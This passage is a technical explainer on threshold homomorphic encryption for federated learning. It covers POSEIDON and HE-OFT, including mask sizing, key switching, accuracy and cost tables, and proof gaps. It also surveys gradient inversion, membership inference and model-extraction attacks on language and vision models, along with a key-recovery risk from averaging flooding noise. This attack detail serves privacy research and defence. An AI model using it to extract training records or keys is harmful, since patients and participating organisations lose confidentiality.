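This result and a together form a new encryption of m under the same joint key, with the larger modulus. Nobody has seen m, provided the masks hid it in step 3.

With ten participants, a refresh took 0.09 seconds and 6.5 MB of communication. While the masked value is unencrypted, POSEIDON also rearranges or averages its entries. The participants apply the same operation to their masks, so the masks still cancel. Rearranging or averaging the entries under encryption would take many slower steps.

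### How large the masks must be

In BFV, a mask can hide a value perfectly. Suppose the scheme encodes whole numbers modulo 100, the value is 42, and the masks are 17, 88 and 60. The masked total is 207, or 7 modulo 100. If at least one mask is uniformly random and secret, every total from 0 to 99 is equally likely, whatever the value. The unrounded total also contains the ciphertext error, so the BFV protocol by Mouchet and colleagues adds flooding noise to the h shares as well.

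This kind of wrapping doesn't work in CKKS, because the two sets of shares use different moduli. Suppose the value is 42, q_old is 1,000 and q_new is 1,000,000. If the masks add up to 700, the hospitals open 742 and subtract 700 to get 42. If the masks add up to 1,165, the total of 1,207 wraps around to 207, and subtracting 1,165 gives −958 instead of 42.

According to a reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *Distributed / Multiparty Bootstrapping*, the participants could correct the wrapping under encryption, but this would require a step of ordinary bootstrapping. CKKS masks must therefore be small enough not to wrap, so they can't hide a value perfectly.

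The masks can still hide the value almost perfectly if they are much larger than it, by the flooding lemma. Suppose the value lies between 0 and 99 and the only secret mask is uniform between 0 and 999. A total of 1,050 shows that the value is at least 51, and a total of 3 shows that it is at most 3. About one total in ten narrows the range of possible values in this way.

For λ bits of security, POSEIDON uses masks 2^λ times as large as the largest possible message. An observer's advantage for one coefficient is then at most 2^−λ. Sav and colleagues give an example with ten participants, messages below 2^55 and λ = 128. Each mask must range up to 2^183, and the remaining modulus must exceed 11 × 2^183 so that the total can't wrap around.

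If the modulus is a product of 60-bit primes, the participants must refresh while four primes remain. They can't use those four for multiplication, and Sav and colleagues estimate the loss at three to four multiplications. But the masks cancel, unlike flooding noise, so they don't make the result less accurate.

If the masks are too small, the refresh exposes part of the intermediate value, which is worse than exposing only the ciphertext error. In POSEIDON, participants refresh ciphertexts while a hospital runs its records through the network one at a time, so the exposed value could come from a single patient's record. As with flooding noise, each hospital's mask has to be large enough on its own, in case the others collude.

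Choosing the size requires an estimate of how large a value can become, and nobody can look at the value to check. Sav and colleagues suggest calculating a probable upper limit from the planned computation and the expected range of the inputs. If a value turned out 1,024 times as large as expected, the bound would weaken from 2^−128 to 2^−118, so the wide margin also protects against moderate errors in the estimate.

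### Switching an answer to one recipient's key

If the hospitals decrypted a prediction in the usual way, anyone who saw the decryption shares could read it. Key switching avoids this by turning a ciphertext under the joint key into one under the recipient's own key.

Suppose the recipient has a secret key s′ and a public key (b′, a′), where b′ is −a′·s′ plus a small error. Each hospital i draws a small random polynomial u_i and sends two values:

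c1·s_i + u_i·b′ + e_i

u_i·a′ + small error

Adding the first values to c0 gives the first half of the new ciphertext, and adding the second values gives its second half. The recipient decrypts it with s′ and gets

Δm + e_ct + (e_A + e_B + e_C) + small errors

Everyone except the recipient sees only an encrypted answer. The recipient sees the unrounded result, so each e_i must be flooding noise, chosen by the same rule as in joint decryption. Joint decryption is a special case of the protocol that Mouchet and colleagues use to switch to a jointly held key, the case where the new key is zero.

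POSEIDON's proof relies on theirs for this step. POSEIDON appeared in September 2020, a month before Li and Micciancio reported their attack on CKKS.

### One encrypted upload per participant

HE-OFT starts from a large model that someone else has trained and published. Kanpak and colleagues used RoBERTa-base for text and ViT-B/16 for images. Each turns an input into 768 numbers, called features. A small final layer then converts the features into one score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the model's answer.

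1. Each hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records without encryption. It trains a final layer and an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model. The adapter never leaves the hospital.
2. The hospital encrypts the change in its final layer under the joint key and uploads it once. It also uploads an encrypted count of its examples for each label.
3. The server combines the changes. Suppose A has 80 examples labelled "fracture", B has 20 and C has none. The weights for "fracture" then change by 0.8 times A's change plus 0.2 times B's.
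4. The combined final layer stays encrypted for good.

The server has to divide by the total number of examples for each label, and it does this under encryption. If the hospitals saw the totals, all but one of them could together subtract their own counts and learn how many fracture patients the last one had.

To query the model, a hospital computes the features on its own machine and sends them encrypted to the server. The server computes the scores, finds the highest and keeps only its label, all under encryption. A quorum, meaning any group of participants large enough to decrypt, then switches the encrypted label to that hospital's key.

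Returning the scores would be much faster but would reveal the model. The final layer is linear, so a participant could calculate all of that layer's weights from 769 sets of scores. With labels alone, Kanpak and colleagues needed about 12,000 to 200,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original 90 per cent of the time. They recommend limiting the number of queries.

Keeping the model secret is another reason to choose the final layer. If the participants shared an encrypted adapter inside the model, every later layer would have to run under encryption, including its nonlinear functions.

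### Accuracy, query times and traffic

Kanpak and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on four text tasks and ViT-B/16 on one image task, CIFAR-100. They divided the data unevenly among ten participants, so each had many examples of a few labels and almost none of the others. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random divisions of the data. "Decrypted model" means the participants also combine their adapters and everyone receives the result.

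| Task | Labels | One participant alone | HE-OFT | Decrypted model | Training on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 47.5 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 92.1 |
| TREC | 6 | 40.0 | 60.7 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 45.1 | 78.9 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 24.9 | 68.6 | 76.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 19.7 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 89.3 |

HE-OFT reached 61 to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 to 48 per cent for a participant training alone. Keeping the model encrypted lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points. In every task except DBpedia, dividing the data among participants and combining their work only once lowered accuracy more than encryption did.

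The AG-News average combines very different results. In one of the three divisions, three participants had too few examples to train. In that division, a shared final layer on the unchanged public model reached only 40 per cent, compared with 74 and 81 per cent in the other two.

Before answering queries, the participants choose whether to use the shared layer with their own adapters or with the unchanged public model. They compare the two options under encryption and decrypt only the choice. This method selected the better option in 12 of the 15 test cases used for the table.

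Encrypted queries are too slow for testing on thousands of examples, so Kanpak and colleagues checked 32 encrypted answers from one AG-News model. All of them matched the unencrypted answers, and the numerical error was far below the smallest gap they observed between the two highest scores.

| Cost with ten participants | 4 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One query on one processor core | 443 s | 1,713 s |
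| One query with a GPU, projected | 56 s | 255 s |
| Traffic per query | 13.5 MiB | 13.5 MiB |
| Training upload per participant | 12 MiB | 44 MiB |

Nearly all the query time goes into finding the highest score. A query that only returns the scores takes 2.6 seconds on one core. CKKS has no direct way to compare two numbers, so the server approximates each comparison with polynomials and has to restore the modulus repeatedly. For the GPU projection, Kanpak and colleagues timed one restoration on an Nvidia H100 and left the other steps on the CPU.

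The server restores the modulus by itself, using special keys that the participants create together. Kanpak and colleagues also tried collective refresh, which cut the time for finding the highest of 100 scores from 1,468 to 113 seconds. However, each query then needed about 1.6 GiB of traffic, and each refresh needed a share from every participant. The keys take 8.7 GiB of traffic once, so they use less data overall than collective refresh after about six such queries.

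Choosing between the two versions of the model is also slow and requires a lot of communication. With 20 participants, 100 labels and collective refresh, it took almost two hours and 145 GiB of traffic, although the group has to do it only once.

### The gap between the proof and the noise

HE-OFT's simulation proof covers a semi-honest server that colludes with any group of participants too small to decrypt. It requires the flooding noise to hide the ciphertext error during key switching. The tested implementation doesn't meet this requirement, as Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge.

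The noise width, eight times that of a fresh encryption, comes from the encryption library's own tests. For ten participants, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 80. The ciphertext error after a query has a standard deviation of about 7,600 with four labels and 114,000 with a hundred. The noise is therefore far narrower than the error it should hide. The rule by Mouchet and colleagues requires the noise to be 2^64 times as wide as the error.

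The implementation can't use that much noise with its current parameters. Its scale factor Δ is 2^45, but with four labels the rule would require noise of about 2^77, which would erase the answer. Meeting the rule would take a larger scale factor and a larger modulus, so every query would be slower and use more data. The published times and traffic are therefore for a configuration that the proof doesn't cover.

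Kanpak and colleagues leave open whether someone could use the poorly hidden error to learn about the other participants' data, but they identify a risk to the key. The server's computation is deterministic, so if a participant submits exactly the same encrypted query repeatedly, the quorum processes the same ciphertext each time with new noise, which the participant can average out over many queries. The estimate of 500,000 repetitions mentioned earlier assumes that the participant colludes with the server, which has the ciphertexts. Neither has to break the protocol, so the risk falls within the semi-honest model that the proof is meant to cover.

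One defence is to refuse duplicate queries. A participant could evade the check by encrypting the same query again, but this would produce a different ciphertext, so the answers would no longer come from repeated decryption of the same ciphertext. Kanpak and colleagues treat these answers as independent samples and point to the 2022 noise rule and regular key replacement to deal with them.

They also recommend increasing the noise to 2^25. The number of repetitions needed grows with the square of the noise, so by their formula it would rise from 500,000 to about 10^18. The larger noise takes up 25 of the 45 bits in the scale factor, leaving 20 for the answer. A label needs only a few bits, and the recipient got the right one in all 150 trials. Query time and traffic stay the same. A system that returned scores or updated weights would have less precision to spare.

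The larger noise is still only 8 to 12 bits wider than the ciphertext error. For polynomials of this size, the 2022 rule requires about 26 bits for a single decryption, even at the low statistical security level of 32. The recommended noise makes averaging impractical, but it is too small to restore the security proof.

### Why the earlier threshold attack does not carry over

Kanpak and colleagues argue that the 2024 attack by Checri and colleagues on threshold BFV doesn't apply to HE-OFT. In that attack, the attacker looks for ciphertexts whose error is exactly zero in some coefficient. To find them, the attacker has to observe whether rounding succeeds or fails, and CKKS decryption has no such rounding step. Kanpak and colleagues also note that the 2024 paper's warning about threshold CKKS concerns systems without flooding noise, while HE-OFT uses some.

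This rules out one method. It doesn't show that the noise is sufficient, and the averaging problem reaches the key without any rounding failures.

The argument also leaves out the 2026 attacks by Colin de Verdière and colleagues on the 2022 t-of-N scheme by Mouchet and colleagues, which HE-OFT builds on. Those attacks involve changes in which participants decrypt, and HE-OFT's implementation requires all of them to take part, so only one group is possible. But the security theorems are meant to hold for any threshold, and Kanpak and colleagues suggest lowering it so that one absent participant can't block every query. Organisations that lower the threshold would have to deal with the attacks first.

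### Why the server has to be honest

When the server asks hospitals B and C to help decrypt a label for A, they receive a ciphertext that looks random. A malicious server working with A could instead send them part of the encrypted final layer, and if they complied, A would receive model weights. With four labels, the whole layer has about 3,000 weights and fits into one ciphertext, so a single forged request could reveal all of it.

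Kanpak and colleagues prove that B can't prevent this by inspecting the ciphertext. An efficient rule that accepted encrypted labels noticeably more often than encrypted weights would let anyone tell encryptions of two known messages apart, which would break the encryption's IND-CPA security. Since B has to accept genuine requests for the system to work, it will accept forged ones about as often.

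From this, Kanpak and colleagues conclude that no protocol in which participants decrypt whatever the server presents can protect the model from a malicious server. Their proof assumes that nothing else B knows is related to the ciphertext's content. B could do better with evidence of where the ciphertext came from, and the researchers describe two ways to provide it.

One way to check the server is for someone to repeat its calculation and compare the results bit by bit. This works because the server restores the modulus alone and deterministically, whereas a collective refresh adds new randomness each time. The checker would need the encrypted final layer and the encrypted query, and would have to repeat every query, each taking up to half an hour on one core. The other way is for the server to prove cryptographically that it did the right calculation. HE-OFT includes neither, so the participants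 have to trust the server to follow the protocol.

HE-OFT also proves privacy against malicious participants when the server is honest, but the proof requires safeguards that the specified protocol doesn't include. Participants would have to prove that their uploads and queries are well formed, and commit to their contributions to the joint key before seeing anyone else's. Without that commitment, the last participant to contribute could choose a contribution that gives it sole control of the key. The others would notice only when decryption failed, after they had uploaded their data.

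### How far this is from training a large model

POSEIDON trains every weight under encryption, but its MNIST network has only about 55,000. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million, more than 2,000 times as many, and uses more complicated nonlinear functions, which CKKS would have to approximate at every training step. Kanpak and colleagues, one of whom also led the work on POSEIDON, call training under encryption "impractical at this scale".

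HE-OFT works with large models because it encrypts only the final layer. That layer has about 3,000 weights for four labels and 77,000 for a hundred, less than 0.1 per cent of the model in every test. The encrypted part of training consists of adding the uploads, one division and one multiplication. Combining the organisations' final layers takes a few seconds, regardless of how many layers the public model has.

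Researchers working with larger models also encrypt only a small part of the parameters. According to Kanpak and colleagues, SHE-LoRA has been run on Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. Each participant encrypts 0.125 per cent of the parameters and sends the rest of its update unencrypted. The encryption takes about four minutes and produces 386 MB of ciphertext per update. All participants share one key and receive the combined result after each round, so the system offers much weaker protection than HE-OFT or POSEIDON.

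Kanpak and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for a model that writes text, because it also ends in a linear layer, but they tested only classification. A text generator would need a separate encrypted answer for every word or word fragment, chosen from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. HE-OFT takes 28 minutes on one core to choose among a hundred labels.

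## What a recovered update or the correct sum reveals about training data

POSEIDON and HE-OFT keep every update encrypted, but in the failures described earlier, a CDKS share exposes one hospital's update and a leaked threshold key exposes all of them. An update is only a list of numbers about a model. How much it reveals about patients depends on the model, how many records went into the update, and how long the hospital trained before sending it.

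The correct sum reveals some of the same information about the training data as a recovered update. Every participant is supposed to receive the sum, so improving the decryption shares can't prevent this leakage.

### From an update back to its examples

In the simplest case, an attacker can recover a training record from its gradients by division. A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose a hospital trains on a single record with the inputs 3 and 5. The gradient for the bias is a number that depends on how wrong the model was, say 0.2. The gradient for each weight is that number times the matching input, so 0.6 and 1.0. Anyone who reads these gradients can divide 0.6 and 1.0 by 0.2 to recover 3 and 5.

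If a second record has inputs 1 and 2 and a bias gradient of 0.3, the gradient totals are 0.5 for the bias and 0.9 and 1.6 for the weights. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total now gives 1.8 and 3.2, a mixture of the two records' inputs.

Attackers can instead search for the records, using a method called gradient inversion. They have the model, as every participant does, so they can start from random data, compute its gradient and adjust the data until that gradient matches the recovered one. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, trace the method to a 2019 attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients, which worked on simple networks. A later version compared the directions of the two gradients and reconstructed images from deeper networks.

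Text is harder to recover because it consists of tokens (words or word fragments), which an attacker can't adjust gradually. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), attackers instead search over the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, then pick the nearest real token. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that these searches can find the tokens but often fail to restore their order.

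### How attention layers reveal tokens

The search is easier for language models because of their attention layers. These layers multiply each token's vector by a matrix of weights, and every column of that matrix's gradient is a combination of the token vectors in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, these combinations cover only a small part of the possible space.

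Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In every combination of them, the third number is the sum of the first two. A token with the vector (1, 1, 0) breaks this rule, so it can't have been in the text. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and very few tokens that weren't in the text pass this kind of test by chance.

An earlier attack, DAGER, checks candidate tokens against this rule one by one. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for vectors that come as close as possible to satisfying it, which also works when the gradient is slightly inaccurate. The attack was tested on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a language model with about four billion weights, using 16-token Wikipedia passages. The attacker was a semi-honest server that knew the number of passages and their lengths. The table shows the percentage overlap between recovered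 and original tokens (ROUGE-1) with different amounts of random noise added to every number in the gradient.

| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER recovered 86 to 94 per cent of the text without noise, but none when noise was added. The noise in these tests hardly affects training, since the model's accuracy held up in a separate test until the noise exceeded 0.01. Kalikman and colleagues did not test the attack with noise between 0.001 and 0.01, which might protect the text better with little loss of accuracy.

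The smallest noise in the table is about 40 times as large as the error that flooding noise left in the earlier CDKS example. If the hospitals exchange gradients, an error that small would do almost nothing to stop this attack.

The attack weakens as the number of tokens approaches the length of the vectors. RoBERTa-base's vectors have 768 numbers, and 768 tokens is little more than a page of text. The tests also used the gradient of one small batch, whereas in federated averaging a hospital often sends the total change after many training steps on thousands of records. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, note that gradient inversion relies on strong assumptions such as small batches or little local training. The recovery rates in the table therefore don't predict how much an attacker could recover from a typical hospital update.

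### Adapters and low-rank fine-tuning

Many organisations fine-tune only a small set of added weights, so their updates contain far fewer numbers, but this does not necessarily protect the data. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attacked bottleneck adapters, which compress each token's vector into fewer numbers and then expand it again. They used the division described above to find which tokens were present, then assembled the tokens into sentences and checked the sentences against the gradients.

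Researchers recovered at least 99 per cent of the tokens in batches of up to eight short texts when the model was BERT, GPT2-Large or Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, recovery stayed at 100 per cent for batches of 128. With GPT2-Large, it fell to zero on two of the three datasets once batches reached 64.

The adapter's width limits how many tokens the attack can recover, and the main tests used wide adapters, half the width of the model's hidden layers. Chen, Luo and colleagues link the GPT2-Large failures to the model reading text in one direction. But Qwen2.5-7B also reads in one direction, so its wider adapter seems a better explanation for its higher recovery rate.

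Their attack does not directly apply to LoRA, which trains two thin matrices beside each large one. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from the LoRA updates of vision transformers and found that LoRA weakens the signal but does not by itself prevent leakage. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) recovered both text and images from LoRA gradients, but their attack requires a malicious server that gives participants a tampered pretrained model. Participants in HE-OFT do not share this kind of update because each keeps its adapter to itself.

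### Testing whether a record was used

Membership inference has a narrower goal than reconstruction. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a participant trained on it. The answer can be sensitive by itself. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, membership reveals a diagnosis.

The simplest tests work because a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. *HE-OFT* cites two results to show how much repeated updates help an attacker. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a test finds 0.18 per cent of the training examples using one snapshot and 25.3 per cent using a participant's updates over many rounds. If an attacker tests 1,000 training examples and 1,000 others, they would find about two training examples with the snapshot, which is hardly better than guessing, and 253 with the updates. In both cases they would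 wrongly flag about one of the others.

Both figures are for older attacks, which Zhu and colleagues tested as baselines on an AlexNet model that ten participants trained on CIFAR-100 for 300 rounds. Their own attack also compares the target's updates with those of the other participants, which show what an update looks like without the tested example. It identified 67 per cent of the training examples at the same false-positive rate.

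*HE-OFT* attributes the rise from 0.18 to 25.3 per cent to repetition alone, but how much repetition helps depends on the test. Another baseline in the same study, which compares the direction of an update with the gradient of the tested example, found 7.3 per cent. A related test, which *United We Defend* (2026) lists among attacks that use changes across rounds, found 54.7 per cent. That is about 7 times as many, compared with 140 times for the pair *HE-OFT* cites.

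More local training makes gradient inversion harder, but Zhu and colleagues found that it strengthened their membership attack. The attack also worked better when participants held very different mixes of image categories. In that case it found more than 98 per cent of the training examples, partly because the category alone often showed which participant an image came from. Hospitals with different specialities could face a similar problem.

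In all these tests, the server reads each participant's updates. Zhu and colleagues state that encrypting the updates blocks their attack. Their results therefore indicate what a server could learn if decryption shares or a leaked key exposed them.

### What the correct sum gives away

With two participants, each can compute the other's update from the sum. If A's change to a weight is −0.02 and the sum is 0.03, A subtracts its own value and gets B's change, 0.05. With N participants, any N − 1 of them can combine their updates and recover the remaining participant's update in the same way.

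Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D have the updates −0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.07. If A, B and C pool their values, they can subtract their total of 0.06 from 0.07 to get D's update, 0.01. If only A and B collude, they learn that C's and D's updates add up to 0.04, but not what each one is.

The security proofs allow colluders to learn whatever follows from their own updates and the sum, so exposing D's update in this way doesn't contradict the proofs.

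Unequal weights can expose a large participant's update even without collusion. Suppose hospitals A, B and C weight their updates by number of records, and A has 90 per cent of the records while B and C have 5 per cent each. If their updates are −0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, the weighted average is −0.014. B can subtract its own contribution of 0.0025, which leaves −0.0165. If B also knows that no update exceeds 0.1 in size, it knows that C contributed at most 0.005 in either direction. A's update must then lie between about −0.024 and −0.013.

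*HE-OFT* notes, citing earlier research, that sums from several rounds can reveal more than one sum alone. If D misses the next round and the others' updates barely change, the sum falls from 0.07 to about 0.06, and the difference is roughly D's update.

The sum can also expose training records even if no one separates it into individual updates. If participants compute gradients from the same model on batches of equal size, the average of their gradients is the gradient of the combined batch. Gradient inversion is harder on this larger batch, and it doesn't reveal whose record was recovered. With small batches, the combined gradient could still contain enough information to recover text.

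Membership inference also works on sums. In an experiment from *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), a participant who saw only the combined updates could tell members from non-members with 72.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.2 per cent for a server that saw individual updates. Hiding individual updates may therefore remove only part of the risk, although the experiment used an older image model.

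A finished model can also leak information about its training data. *HE-OFT* tested attacks on the models its system would release if it did not keep them encrypted. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the strongest attack correctly identified 7 to 9 per cent of the training examples for CIFAR-100 and 4 to 5 per cent for Banking77. Attacks using only the labels HE-OFT returns did about as well as guessing on the three text tasks tested.

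### What differential privacy adds

Encryption controls who can read an update, while differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from what they read. Its strict form requires that adding or removing one record makes any possible result at most e^ε times as likely. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

A participant usually limits how far each record can move the gradient, a step called clipping, and then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Each round uses up more of the privacy budget, which is measured by ε. In the simplest accounting, a hundred rounds with an ε of 0.01 each add up to a total ε of 1.

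*HE-OFT* bounds an attacker's membership advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) by e^ε − 1. The table compares this bound with the accuracy that FedAUXfdp, a one-round training system, loses on CIFAR-10.

| Privacy budget ε | Bound on membership advantage | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 41.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 62.6 |

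The bound of 1.72 is useless because an advantage can never exceed 1. *HE-OFT* concludes that differential privacy constrains an attack only when ε is below about 0.69. This understates the protection against attacks that must avoid identifying non-members as members. Under the strict definition of differential privacy, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. With an ε of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker can find at most 0.27 per cent of the members. Many systems use a looser definition that allows a small extra probability of failure, which raises this limit slightly.

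The privacy guarantee from added noise covers only the unit that the noise was designed to hide, which may be one record or a participant's whole dataset. It also depends on when the participants add the noise. If they add it only after decrypting the sum, it does not protect an update that leaks from a decryption share. If each participant adds noise to its update before encrypting it, the noise stays in the update even when the encryption fails.

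Colluders can subtract their own noise, as with flooding. Suppose ten hospitals each add a tenth of the variance that the guarantee requires. If nine collude and subtract their noise, what remains is only about a third as wide as required. To withstand this, each hospital has to add the full variance, which makes the average less accurate.

Strong noise can also ruin the model. Chen, Luo and colleagues clipped gradients to a size of 1 and then added noise. Noise of width 0.01 did not stop their attack at all, while a width of 2 reduced recovery to below 2 per cent but, they report, made the model unusable.

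### Does CKKS noise protect the training data?

*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* suggests that CKKS may provide some extra privacy because it naturally leaves noise in the combined result. This is plausible, since any independent noise makes the result less informative, but designers choose a scale factor Δ large enough that this noise barely affects the result.

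In the earlier example with a Δ of about 2^90, the noise changes the average by about one part in a million. If one patient's record moves the average change in a weight by 0.0001, that is about a hundred times the noise, so the noise can't hide whether the record was in the training data.

Even a much smaller effect can be detectable across a whole model. If a record shifts each of 2^20 weights by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, an attacker who knows what shift to look for can combine the evidence from all the weights into a signal about a hundred times as strong as the noise.

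A group could choose a smaller Δ so that the same noise affects the result more. Reducing Δ from 2^90 to 2^80 would raise the relative noise to about one part in a thousand. To get differential privacy from this noise, the group would still have to clip each record's influence, calculate the privacy budget over all rounds and accept the loss of accuracy. This would not work in BFV, where rounding removes the noise from the result.
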